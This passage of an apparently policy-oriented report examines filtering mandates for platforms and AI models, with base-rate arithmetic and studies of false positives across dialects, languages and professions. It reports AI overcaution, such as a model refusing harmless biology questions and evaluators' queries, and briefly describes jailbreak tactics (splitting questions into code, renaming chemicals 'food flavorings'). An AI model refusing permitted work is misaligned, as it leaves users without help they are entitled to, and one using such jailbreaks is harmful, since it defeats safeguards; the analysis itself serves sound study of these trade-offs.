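The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, creates a different problem for laws that compel scanning. It restricts the government, not private companies, so if a cloud storage company scans its customers' files for its own reasons, finds child sexual abuse material and reports it, prosecutors can generally use what it found. If a statute forces the company to scan, a court may treat the company as a government agent and the scan as a warrantless search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under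 federal rules, although it found the tests reasonable.

A law that compels providers to scan for child sexual abuse material is meant to catch more offenders, but it might let some go free. Defendants could ask judges to exclude the images that the scans had found. Congress has avoided this problem by requiring providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, while expressly not requiring them to search for it. Courts have relied on this distinction when treating companies' voluntary scans as private searches.

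The risk is greatest for private files and messages. People have little expectation of privacy in what they post publicly, and a filter that only blocks requests to undress Anna does not produce evidence for a prosecutor. The objection hardly applies to Minnesota's law, which does not require companies to report anybody. It would apply more strongly to a law that made chatbot companies search their users' conversations for signs of crime and pass the results to the police.

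### Britain, India and Brazil

Other countries have adopted preventive duties without making every failure a breach. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a platform that follows them counts as complying. Ofcom's first code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommends that certain large or high-risk services compare uploads with a database of known child sexual abuse images. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed similar matching for intimate images shared without consent, and automated detection of other illegal material where accurate tools are available. The Act requires Ofcom to consider how accurate and unbiased such technology is, and bars it from recommending the scanning of private messages in the codes.

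India's amended rules on synthetic media, in force since 20 February 2026, are closer to the Amsterdam order because they apply to services that make images as well as those that host them. A service that lets users create synthetic media must take "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures to prevent unlawful material, including intimate images made without consent. It must label lawful synthetic media, and large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and try to verify the answer. The rules also cut the time for removing intimate images after a complaint from 24 hours to two hours. A service that fails to take due care risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

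A 2014 Brazilian law made platforms liable for most user posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that this protected people too little. Platforms now have to act on a complaint in most cases, though claims about harm to reputation still need a court order. They must also act to prevent the mass circulation of certain grave material, including child pornography, terrorism and incitement to suicide. They are liable for a "systemic failure" to take adequate measures against it, but a single illegal post does not prove such a failure.

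| Rule | What the company must prevent | Does one missed item breach the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Russmedia ruling, EU | Publishing sensitive data about somebody without consent | Disputed |
| Amsterdam order | Images that undress Dutch residents without consent; child sexual abuse material | Yes |
| Minnesota law | Realistic images that add an intimate part to a picture of a real person | Apparently yes |
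| EU nudification ban | Intimate images of identifiable people without consent | Not if the safeguards are adequate |
| UK code | Known child sexual abuse images, on certain services | Not if the platform follows the code |
| India's rules | Unlawful synthetic media | Not if the measures were reasonable |
| Brazil's ruling | Mass circulation of listed grave material | Not unless the failure is systemic |

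Brazil's test deals best with the problem xAI raised in Amsterdam, because the court would ask how the whole system performed instead of whether one image got through. It is also harder to apply. A victim can easily show that an image exists, but proving a systemic failure takes data on how many requests a filter received and how many it missed, and usually only the company has those data. A Brazilian-style rule would therefore work better if companies had to give regulators their filters' error rates, and if honestly reporting a few failures did not by itself lead to a fine.

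## Why filters block lawful material

Courts and legislators who order filtering usually let the company choose the software, and that choice largely determines how much lawful material the filter blocks. Some filters look for copies of known files, some score previously unseen material, and some check a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

### How the filters work

A matching filter compares each upload with a list of files that someone has already judged illegal. The software converts each listed image and each upload into a short code, or hash, and flags the upload if its hash matches one on the list. Exact hashing finds only identical files, so changing one pixel defeats it. Perceptual hashing, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also finds cropped or resized copies.

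Filters that match uploads against a list of known material miss every new image. They produce few false positives, and many of those come from mistakes in the list or from context that matching does not assess. If somebody lists a lawful picture by mistake, the filter blocks every copy of it. A match also cannot show whether a film clip is part of a lawful review.

A classifier can catch new images. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and it scores each new item by how closely it resembles the forbidden kind. A law against fake nudes needs something like this, because most of the pictures are new. But a classifier blocks some lawful images and misses some forbidden ones.

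Chatbot safeguards apply classifiers to a conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version of these classifiers, which targeted chemical weapons. One classifier read the user's prompt, and another scored the answer as the model wrote it and cut it off if the score rose too high. Together they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent.

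Attackers adapted by splitting a forbidden question into pieces within computer code, or by getting the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. The typical false positive is a chemistry student's homework that looks like weapons research.

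### Setting the threshold

A classifier scores each item, and the company blocks those that score at or above a threshold it chooses. Suppose a filter gives Anna's fake nude 0.8, a family's beach photograph 0.6 and a second fake nude 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 blocks Anna's picture and allows the beach photograph, but it also allows the second fake. To block that one, the company has to lower the threshold to 0.5, which blocks the beach photograph too.

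Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks while keeping wrong refusals under fixed limits. A company more worried about missing harmful requests can accept more wrong refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

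A better filter can block fewer lawful requests without letting through as many additional harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, cutting biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in its tests. The filter still generally blocked harmful requests and professional research with possible military uses.

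*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar difference between models asked to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins (76.4 per cent) but only 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. The researchers built the test set themselves, so these rates do not predict how often either model would refuse an ordinary user.

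### A hundred million images a day

When the harm is rare, most flags are wrong, and this problem is much larger on a big platform than for the image editor. Suppose users upload 100 million images a day and one in 10,000 is illegal. The filter catches 95 per cent of the illegal images and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones.

There are 10,000 illegal images, of which the filter flags 9,500. There are 99,990,000 lawful ones, of which it flags about 100,000. So it flags about 109,500 images in total, and fewer than one flag in eleven is right. In general, if π is the base rate, TPR the share of illegal images the filter catches and FPR the share of lawful images it wrongly flags, then

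precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR).

For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about 9,500 of the 99,990,000 lawful images, the same as the number of illegal images it catches. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.01 per cent. The filter would have to make a tenth as many false alarms while still catching 95 per cent of the illegal images.

| Illegal images | False-positive rate | Illegal images flagged | Lawful images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
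|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 950,000 | 99,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,500 | about 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,500 | about 10,000 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001% | 9,500 | about 1,000 | 90% |

The first two rows describe the same filter on different platforms. A vendor that tests its product on a collection with many illegal images can therefore report a high precision that no ordinary platform would see. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, says that its classifier for child sexual abuse images can reach 99 per cent precision with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Both figures can be true only if about a tenth of the test images were illegal.

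The best choice of filter can depend on the base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images and calculated what share of their alerts would be correct if 1 per cent of images were AI-generated. Nearly nine in ten alerts from a system that combined several detectors would be wrong, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times that of one detector used alone. More than half of the single detector's alerts would be correct.

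### Error rates on chatbots

Sharma and colleagues ran their filter on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too small an increase to be statistically significant. The filter wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam used to test AI models, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Few people ask a chatbot graduate chemistry questions, so a filter can have a low average error rate and still fail often in one subject.

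For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter on real conversations without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper reports the share of all conversations flagged, correctly or not. Since almost all conversations are harmless, the false-positive rate still can't be much above 0.05 per cent. The figure alone does not give the filter's precision, the share of flags that are correct. If one conversation in a million really sought help with a weapon, at most one flag in 500 would be right.

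These filters covered only weapons. Fable 5's filters covered more topics, and Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure also comes from real use and does not separate correct flags from mistaken ones.

Outsiders could test Fable 5 only with questions they chose themselves. In June, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave it 120 exam questions. Its safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 in high-school biology but only 11 of 15 in virology. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The sample was small and had far more biology than ordinary conversations do, but the questions were plainly harmless, so the blocks were mistakes. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent with its safeguards on.

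### Error rates in scanning for child abuse images

Several companies voluntarily scan email and messages for child sexual abuse images, and a temporary EU law required them to report their errors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the results.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, matching known images | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm |
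| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored, as a share of all items acted on |
| Yubo, a social app, new images and grooming | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases in which moderators took no action |

Google, Meta and Yubo all used real traffic, so their figures reflect real base rates. But the figures give the share of flags or removals that were mistaken, not the share of lawful images wrongly flagged or removed, and each company counted differently. Google's 2024 figure represents ten mistakes among 1,834 flagged items. Meta counted a mistake only if it restored the item, so it missed wrong removals that nobody challenged. Yubo's higher rates are to be expected of software that looks for new material.

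Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate, but it reported finding about 26,000 items among 9.6 billion in 2024, or roughly one in 370,000. If illegal images were that rare on the platform in the example, the same classifier would catch about 257 of them a day and still flag 100,000 lawful ones, so roughly one flag in 390 would be correct.

German police received 205,728 tips in 2024 from the American clearing house for reports of child abuse, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the federal police and the government's commissioner on child abuse. Of these, 106,353 concerned something criminal under German law. Not all the others were filter errors, because companies report under American law and some tips begin with a user's complaint. Police leaders said they eventually passed about 16,000 cases to state authorities,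 according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether the scanning was proportionate, but saw no sign that it was disproportionate. Breyer objects in *Chat control evaluation report* that lawmakers should not permanently limit privacy on such evidence. He has a good point about the data, since companies allowed to read private messages can reasonably be required to count their mistakes in the same way.

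### The best case for filters

The argument for filtering is strongest for known images. In tests, PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was no more than one in 50 billion, which would mean about one false match every five years at Microsoft's volume. Errors in the list of known images would add more, but Google's reviewers confirmed more than 99 per cent of its matches in 2024. By comparison, about 4.2 per cent of the copyright notices that Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied named the wrong material. A reactive system can therefore be less accurate than a good matching filter. Matching also spares victims from finding and reporting every new copy of a picture.

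Even a weaker filter can be useful if a person checks what it flags. In the example, suppose reviewers clear 95 per cent of the lawful images and confirm 98 per cent of the illegal ones. They would remove about 9,300 illegal images and 5,000 lawful ones, raising the share of removed images that are illegal from 9 to 65 per cent. At 30 seconds an image, this would take about 114 people working eight hours a day. A large platform can afford that, but strangers would see 100,000 lawful and perhaps private pictures every day.

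Companies can reduce this work by sending people only the cases in which the filter is unsure. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a filter that handed off the half of cases in which it was least confident, and its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent. But with 100 million images, people would still have to check 50 million, which is far too many. Anthropic's newer system uses software for the second check. In one version, a classifier that uses little compute screened all traffic and sent about 10 per cent to a more accurate one, which made the decision.

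Published error rates may not show how much of the work people did. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested software that screens instructions to AI agents. It calculated a false-positive rate of either 11.70 or 1.51 per cent from the same run, depending on how it counted the filter's decisions. In that run, 68.5 per cent of all traffic went to a reviewer. A regulator comparing filters would need to know the share of traffic each one sends to reviewers as well as its error rates.

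### How liability moves the threshold

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Safety-Flag* (2026) expresses this as a cost:

R = (1−π)·FA + π·λ·Miss.

FA is the share of harmless items that a filter flags, Miss is the share of harmful items it lets through, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Among the models compared, the one with the lowest weighted error changed with both π and λ.

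A company uses its own λ, which depends heavily on the law. Suppose the platform could use a stricter threshold that catches 99 per cent of illegal images instead of 95 per cent, but also blocks 2 per cent of lawful ones. Each day it would miss 100 illegal images instead of 500, and block about 1.9 million more lawful ones. If each miss costs the platform €1,000 in expected fines and damages, the stricter threshold saves €400,000 a day. If each wrong block costs it one cent in lost advertising, the extra blocks cost about €19,000 a day, so the platform would choose the stricter threshold.

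The platform blocks about 4,750 more lawful images for each additional illegal one it stops. Whether society should want that depends on the material. Some people would accept it to stop images of child abuse, but few would accept it to stop pirated film clips.

Liability also discourages review. If checking an image costs 25 cents, reviewing every flag at the original setting costs about €27,000 a day, while deleting the 100,000 lawful images unseen costs about €1,000. Review can also set off a knowledge trigger, which Keller notes gives a cautious platform another reason to remove the upload. Smaller sites may not be able to afford either option. Heidrich, in *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ*, expects small open forums to close or become private groups, which would remove all their lawful posts at once.

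Punishing a company when its filter misses harmful use can lead it to block more harmless use, as a case from June 2026 shows. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

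Commercial incentives can limit over-blocking, though. People have asked Google to remove nearly 7 million pages from its search results under European data protection law, and Keller reports that Google considers 3.2 million of those requests legally invalid. Google could have avoided legal risk by granting them all, but removing useful pages makes a search engine worse. Similarly, Anthropic has a commercial reason to fix Fable 5's biology filter, because frustrated customers can switch to a competitor. The incentive is much weaker for a platform that wrongly deletes one holiday photograph.

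Lawmakers can discourage wrong blocks by making them costly too, as China does by limiting how many harmless questions a model may refuse. In the example, the company would return to the looser threshold if each wrong block cost it more than about 21 cents.

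## Who pays for false positives

A filter's mistakes can fall unevenly on its users. If a chatbot wrongly refuses one harmless request in a hundred, every user might lose an occasional answer, or a few users might lose nearly all of theirs. The harm also depends on what the company does after the filter flags something. If an image editor refuses to crop a man's beach photograph, he can open another program, but if a platform wrongly bans him for child abuse and reports him to the police, he may lose years of messages and come under suspicion.

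Researchers have measured some of these effects by running the same filter on different groups' words. The evidence on wrongful bans is mostly complaints, which can show that mistakes happen but not how often.

### Speakers whose words resemble abuse

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, describe the 2019 research that made the problem widely known. Maarten Sap and colleagues examined hand-labelled tweets that engineers often used to train hate-speech filters. Models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told the labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labellers.

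More recent tests still find a gap. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used toxicity model, toxic-bert, on African American and Standard American English. On average, the model's toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for the African American text, and its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. How many extra posts a platform would remove depends on its score threshold. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training. These models agreed with human preferences about 4 per cent less often on African American text than on matching text in mainstream English. A chatbot trained with them might serve speakers of African American English worse, but that is an inference.

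Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. For each language they used about 140 hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and at least 418 harmless ones that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The table shows results for two of the newer systems, PolyGuard and the larger version of Qwen3Guard, in four of the languages.

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
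|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The false-positive rates are far higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose difficult cases. Hate speech is also outside both systems' main task, which is judging requests to chatbots, and the researchers' company builds detection systems itself. The differences between languages are more informative. PolyGuard flagged more harmless statements in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. Arabic speakers would therefore lose more harmless posts and still see more abuse than speakers of most other languages.

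These filters probably silence some of the people targeted by the abuse. A smaller version of Qwen3Guard flagged about two-thirds of the statements that quoted or mentioned hate speech to oppose it, and about half of the English statements in which members of a group used a slur for that group affectionately or proudly. In an older study that Sabadin and colleagues cite, a toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

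### Accounts banned for child abuse

In 2025 many Instagram users complained that its owner, Meta, had wrongly banned them for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. CTV News reported that Meta disabled the business account of Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ, on 26 April. Meta told him that an appeal would take a day or two, but about 130 days later he had heard nothing. A local television report in the AI Incident Database describes a nurse in a children's intensive care unit who lost her account for the same stated reason. More than 500 people contacted the BBC about such bans, according to TechRound, and Meta restored several accounts after the broadcaster asked about them. Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly removed some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem.

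Nobody can calculate an error rate from these complaints because the people who made them chose to contact the BBC, some may have broken the rules, and the reports do not establish which software or reviewer made each decision. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If Meta had been wrong about even a hypothetical 1 per cent of them, it would have removed 6,350 accounts by mistake.

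Kashmir Hill described a more serious kind of mistake in The New York Times in 2022. A San Francisco father had photographed his small son's groin because a doctor needed to see an infection. Google's software correctly detected a naked child and flagged the pictures, but it had no way to detect their medical purpose. The company closed the father's account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

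Weak reports also burden the police. Almost half of the American tips that BMI, BKA and UBSKM counted in 2024 concerned nothing criminal under German law. Officers had to look at these tips, and sometimes at lawful private pictures, whether or not a filter had made the mistake. Heise online reported that the volume was already overwhelming the federal police.

### Writers mistaken for machines

Schools and publishers use software to detect AI-written text. No law on AI requires them to, but these detectors, like other filters, sometimes flag people wrongly, and those people may be accused of cheating.

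In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that, on average, the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of the TOEFL essays to AI but were almost always right about the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, a result that *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) mistakenly attributes to a single detector. This is probably because detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

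That sample was small, and the two groups wrote about different things. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used a much larger sample of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native academics, each paired with a professionally edited version. It measured false positives on the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. Six of the 13 detectors wrongly flagged more than 88 per cent of the originals, and one of those six flagged all of them. Three flagged between 17 and 25 per cent, and four flagged fewer than 1 per cent. Editing made some detectors more likely to flag the same manuscript and others less likely.

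A non-native writer's risk of being falsely flagged depends heavily on which detector an institution buys. Park and colleagues had no native speakers for comparison, so their results do not measure the gap that Liang found. They also used each detector's standard settings, and a better threshold might improve some of the worst ones. A low false-positive rate is not enough to make a detector good, since a program that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero.

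The measured gap in false positives between autistic and other writers is small. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, ran a 2019 detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 per cent of posts from general forums. After they cut the posts to the same length, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent, a difference of five posts per thousand. They inferred who was autistic from the forum, so the groups overlap, and a current detector might behave differently.

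The EU's AI Act may change who gets accused of cheating with AI. It requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect, and Anthropic now puts a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, into its newer models' text. Educational organisations can apply to use the detector. It should rarely flag an essay that a student wrote without AI, even if the vocabulary is plain. But according to Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Anthropic also marks text that its model only translated or tidied, which the EU's code does not require. Masnick expects people to use the mark to accuse honest users of cheating. If that happens, many of those wrongly accused could again be non-native writers, because they have more reason to ask for help with their English.

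### Biologists and security testers

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5 per cent of sessions. That average could mean that every user hits a filter in one session in twenty, or that one user in twenty hits it every time. Complaints suggest that biologists were close to the second case. Silicon Canals reported that when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease), the model handed the question to a weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

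Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin" that blocks requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. Programmers and office workers therefore got Fable 5 sooner, but the burden fell on biologists, whose blocked requests were answered by a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A student asking about proteins loses little from this, but a scientist designing a drug may lose more.

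Anthropic says the biology filter still catches what it is meant to catch after its August update. If so, roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that Fable 5 turned away at launch were acceptable by the company's current standard.

Professional researchers gained much less from the update. The filter still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design because the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to harm them. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic does not count such a block as a false positive because the filter worked as intended, but the vaccine researcher still does not get an answer. A published false-positive rate can therefore fall to nearly zero while the filter still blocks legitimate work across a whole profession.

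Security testers are in a similar position. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the hacking filter intervenes about 60 per cent less often per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of this drop comes from a new rule that lets the model look for software flaws, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the filter became. The safeguards still redirect penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems to find weak points. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns people who do security work to expect "high fallback rates".

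According to the same help page, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before giving any answer, including those its biology filter blocks. The company says this deters coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that false positives are rarest in the categories it charges for. If Anthropic blocks a harmless request in one of these categories, the customer still pays a small amount and gets no answer.

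Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models without telling the users affected. After AI researchers protested, it made these limits visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). It also warned that users might meet more false positives while it refined the filters. Independent evaluators could not fully test the model because it refused or redirected some of their questions (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*), so everyone who relies on outside evaluations knows less about it.

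### Small providers

A filter costs roughly the same to build for a small site as for a large one. If a filtering system costs €200,000 a year, a platform with 10 million users pays two cents per user, while a hobby forum with 5,000 members pays €40 per member. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID, the system that matches YouTube uploads against copyrighted works, and few of its competitors could afford that.

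The Russmedia ruling makes sites responsible for personal data in their users' posts. Erik Tuchtfeld, writing for Verfassungsblog, fears that it could threaten the existence of small services such as servers on Mastodon, a social network run largely by volunteers. Courts may require less of such services than he expects. If the services do close, a filter's false-positive rate will not include what their members lose.

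Shared tools can lower the cost. Microsoft gives PhotoDNA to qualifying organisations free of charge, and a small chatbot company can download guard models like those in the table. But a small company without the staff to adjust the software may accept its standard settings, which could leave speakers of the worst-served languages facing more false positives.

Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, with a similar side effect. The DSA spares small platforms the cost of an internal complaints system, so their users have fewer ways to challenge a wrongful removal. Audits are easier to confine to companies that can afford them. If the yearly audit in Illinois cost $2 million, it would take 0.4 per cent of revenue from a developer at the law's $500 million threshold, but 10 per cent from one with $20 million in revenue.

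### The people a filter misses

Women and children bear most of the harm when an image filter is too lax. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined about 20,000 images that Grok made around the new year of 2026. Roughly half showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of the images appeared to show someone aged 18 or under. The researchers used software to classify the images, so the figures are approximate.

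Victims of child abuse also depend on filters that scan private files and messages. The German government said in October 2025 that a considerable share of the cases police solve depends on tips from American companies, according to a Bundestag (2025) paper. BDK, a German detectives' union, warned that many investigations would never begin without a legal basis for voluntary scanning, but it rejects a law that would compel companies to scan because such a law would interfere too much with private communication. Filters that do not work in a community's language can also miss posts that harm that community. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report, which said that Meta's systems had failed to properly handle posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

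There is a good argument for putting victims' interests first when the harm is fake nudes. A user who is wrongly refused chose to use the editor, benefits from it on other days, and can usually try something else. Anna never used the editor, gained nothing from it, and could not have avoided the harm. Many people would think it fair for the filter to refuse 100 harmless requests to stop nine fake nudes.

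The argument gets weaker as the consequences for the user become more serious. The filter in that example flagged 109 requests, 100 of them from innocent people. Refusing every request denies those 100 people an edited picture, but banning every user behind the requests would punish them, and reporting them to the police would be indefensible. A company can set a much higher threshold for banning a user than for refusing a request, and have a person check the evidence before it contacts the police. That protects Anna just as well, because refusing the request stops the picture from being made.

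### Whether appeals find the mistakes

An appeal corrects a mistake only if the person affected knows about it, objects and gets an answer. Uploaders rarely object to claims from YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID. In the first half of 2021, it made about 722 million claims against videos, according to the company's first copyright transparency report. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5 per cent, and won 60 per cent of those disputes.

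YouTube withdrew about 2.2 million claims, or 0.3 per cent of the total, which is the lowest the error rate could reasonably be. The real rate may be higher, because some people accept a wrong claim to avoid the trouble of arguing. But people with a strong case are more likely to object, so the 60 per cent does not apply to undisputed claims.

Doak's case is a different kind of failure, because he appealed and nobody answered. Meta reported its scanning errors to the European Commission by counting the items it restored, so an unanswered appeal counted as a correct removal. A firm deadline for answering appeals would help him and make the statistics more accurate. The DSA's complaint rules protect users in the EU, so they don't cover Doak, who lives in Canada.

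Chatbot users have less recourse than this. A user whose question Fable 5 refuses can rephrase it or send feedback, which Anthropic uses to improve its filters. The feedback may help later users, but it does not entitle the sender to a decision on the refusal.

### Verified access for professionals

A company can also verify professionals' identities and relax the filter for them. In theory this lowers false positives without raising false negatives much, because a hospital laboratory is a far less likely source of an attack than an anonymous account.

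Anthropic runs two such programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. The life sciences programme had enrolled its first participants by August 2026, but researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use the weaker Opus models (Anthropic). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only certain organisations in the United States could use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, about the November version, still describes access for "a set of vetted organizations".

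OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The programme is open to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their governance and security before admitting them.

These conditions are sensible for dangerous knowledge, but they favour large, well-connected institutions. A student, a freelance security tester or a biologist at a poor university abroad may do equally lawful work and fail to qualify. Neither Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 nor OpenAI's description of its programme gives the number of applicants, the number of refusals or the waiting times. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether verified access helps most of the affected professionals or a small minority.

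### Error rates for each group

A company that publishes only an average can hide the fact that its filter barely works for some group. The DSA partly prevents this by requiring the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Those reports would reveal a problem in Polish, but not one in Arabic, Hindi or African American English.

Publishing only false positive rates would mislead. In the table, Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless statements in Hindi than in the other languages, so Hindi speakers appear best treated. But it also missed 77 per cent of the hateful statements in Hindi, because it largely failed to interpret the text. Sabadin and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both error rates for every language or dialect, with the number of cases behind each.

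Small samples can make a filter's error rates appear to differ between languages when they don't. If a filter makes mistakes on exactly 10 per cent of cases in each of ten languages, and a tester tries 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by chance by about 9 percentage points on average. According to the researchers' simulations, a tester needs about 200 cases per language for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one whose error rate is 10 points higher than the rest, and about 800 for a 5-point difference. Collecting these cases takes native speakers, since machine translations do not reflect how people write. The expense is modest for a large platform, but for small dialects somebody would first have to create the tests.

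### Limits on wrongful refusals

Lawmakers could also limit how often a filter may refuse harmless requests, as China does. But a limit on the overall rate does little to protect minorities. China's rule allows 15 wrong refusals in a sample of 300 questions, and all 15 could concern the same ethnic group. A separate limit for each group would prevent this if the samples were large enough.

A company could meet a limit on false positives by building a more accurate filter or by choosing a laxer one, and the laxer filter would harm victims. If a platform replaced PolyGuard with Qwen3Guard, its false positive rate on the English test cases would fall from 60.7 to 26.2 per cent, and it would miss about eight more of every 100 hateful statements. On the Arabic test cases, the false positive rate would fall by a similar amount, but the platform would miss about 48 more of every 100. A limit on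 false positives therefore also needs a limit on false negatives in the same languages.

The limits can differ by type of request. Nearly all the danger in an image editor comes from requests to change what a real person is wearing. A legislator could let the company refuse a fifth of the harmless requests of that type, and only one in a thousand requests to crop a photograph or brighten the sky. Some people who wanted to see themselves in a new coat would be refused, but most users would hardly notice the filter.

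## How proactive duties are gamed

A company can obey a proactive duty without making anyone safer. This may be deliberate, but it can also happen because the law measures the wrong thing or the technology changes after the law passes. Evidence usually shows what a company did but seldom why. For frontier AI, much of the concern is based only on companies' incentives, because most of the laws are very new or not yet in force. The best-documented failure involves an older New York City law on hiring software.

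### Staying below the threshold

The American laws on frontier models start at 10²⁶ training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high.

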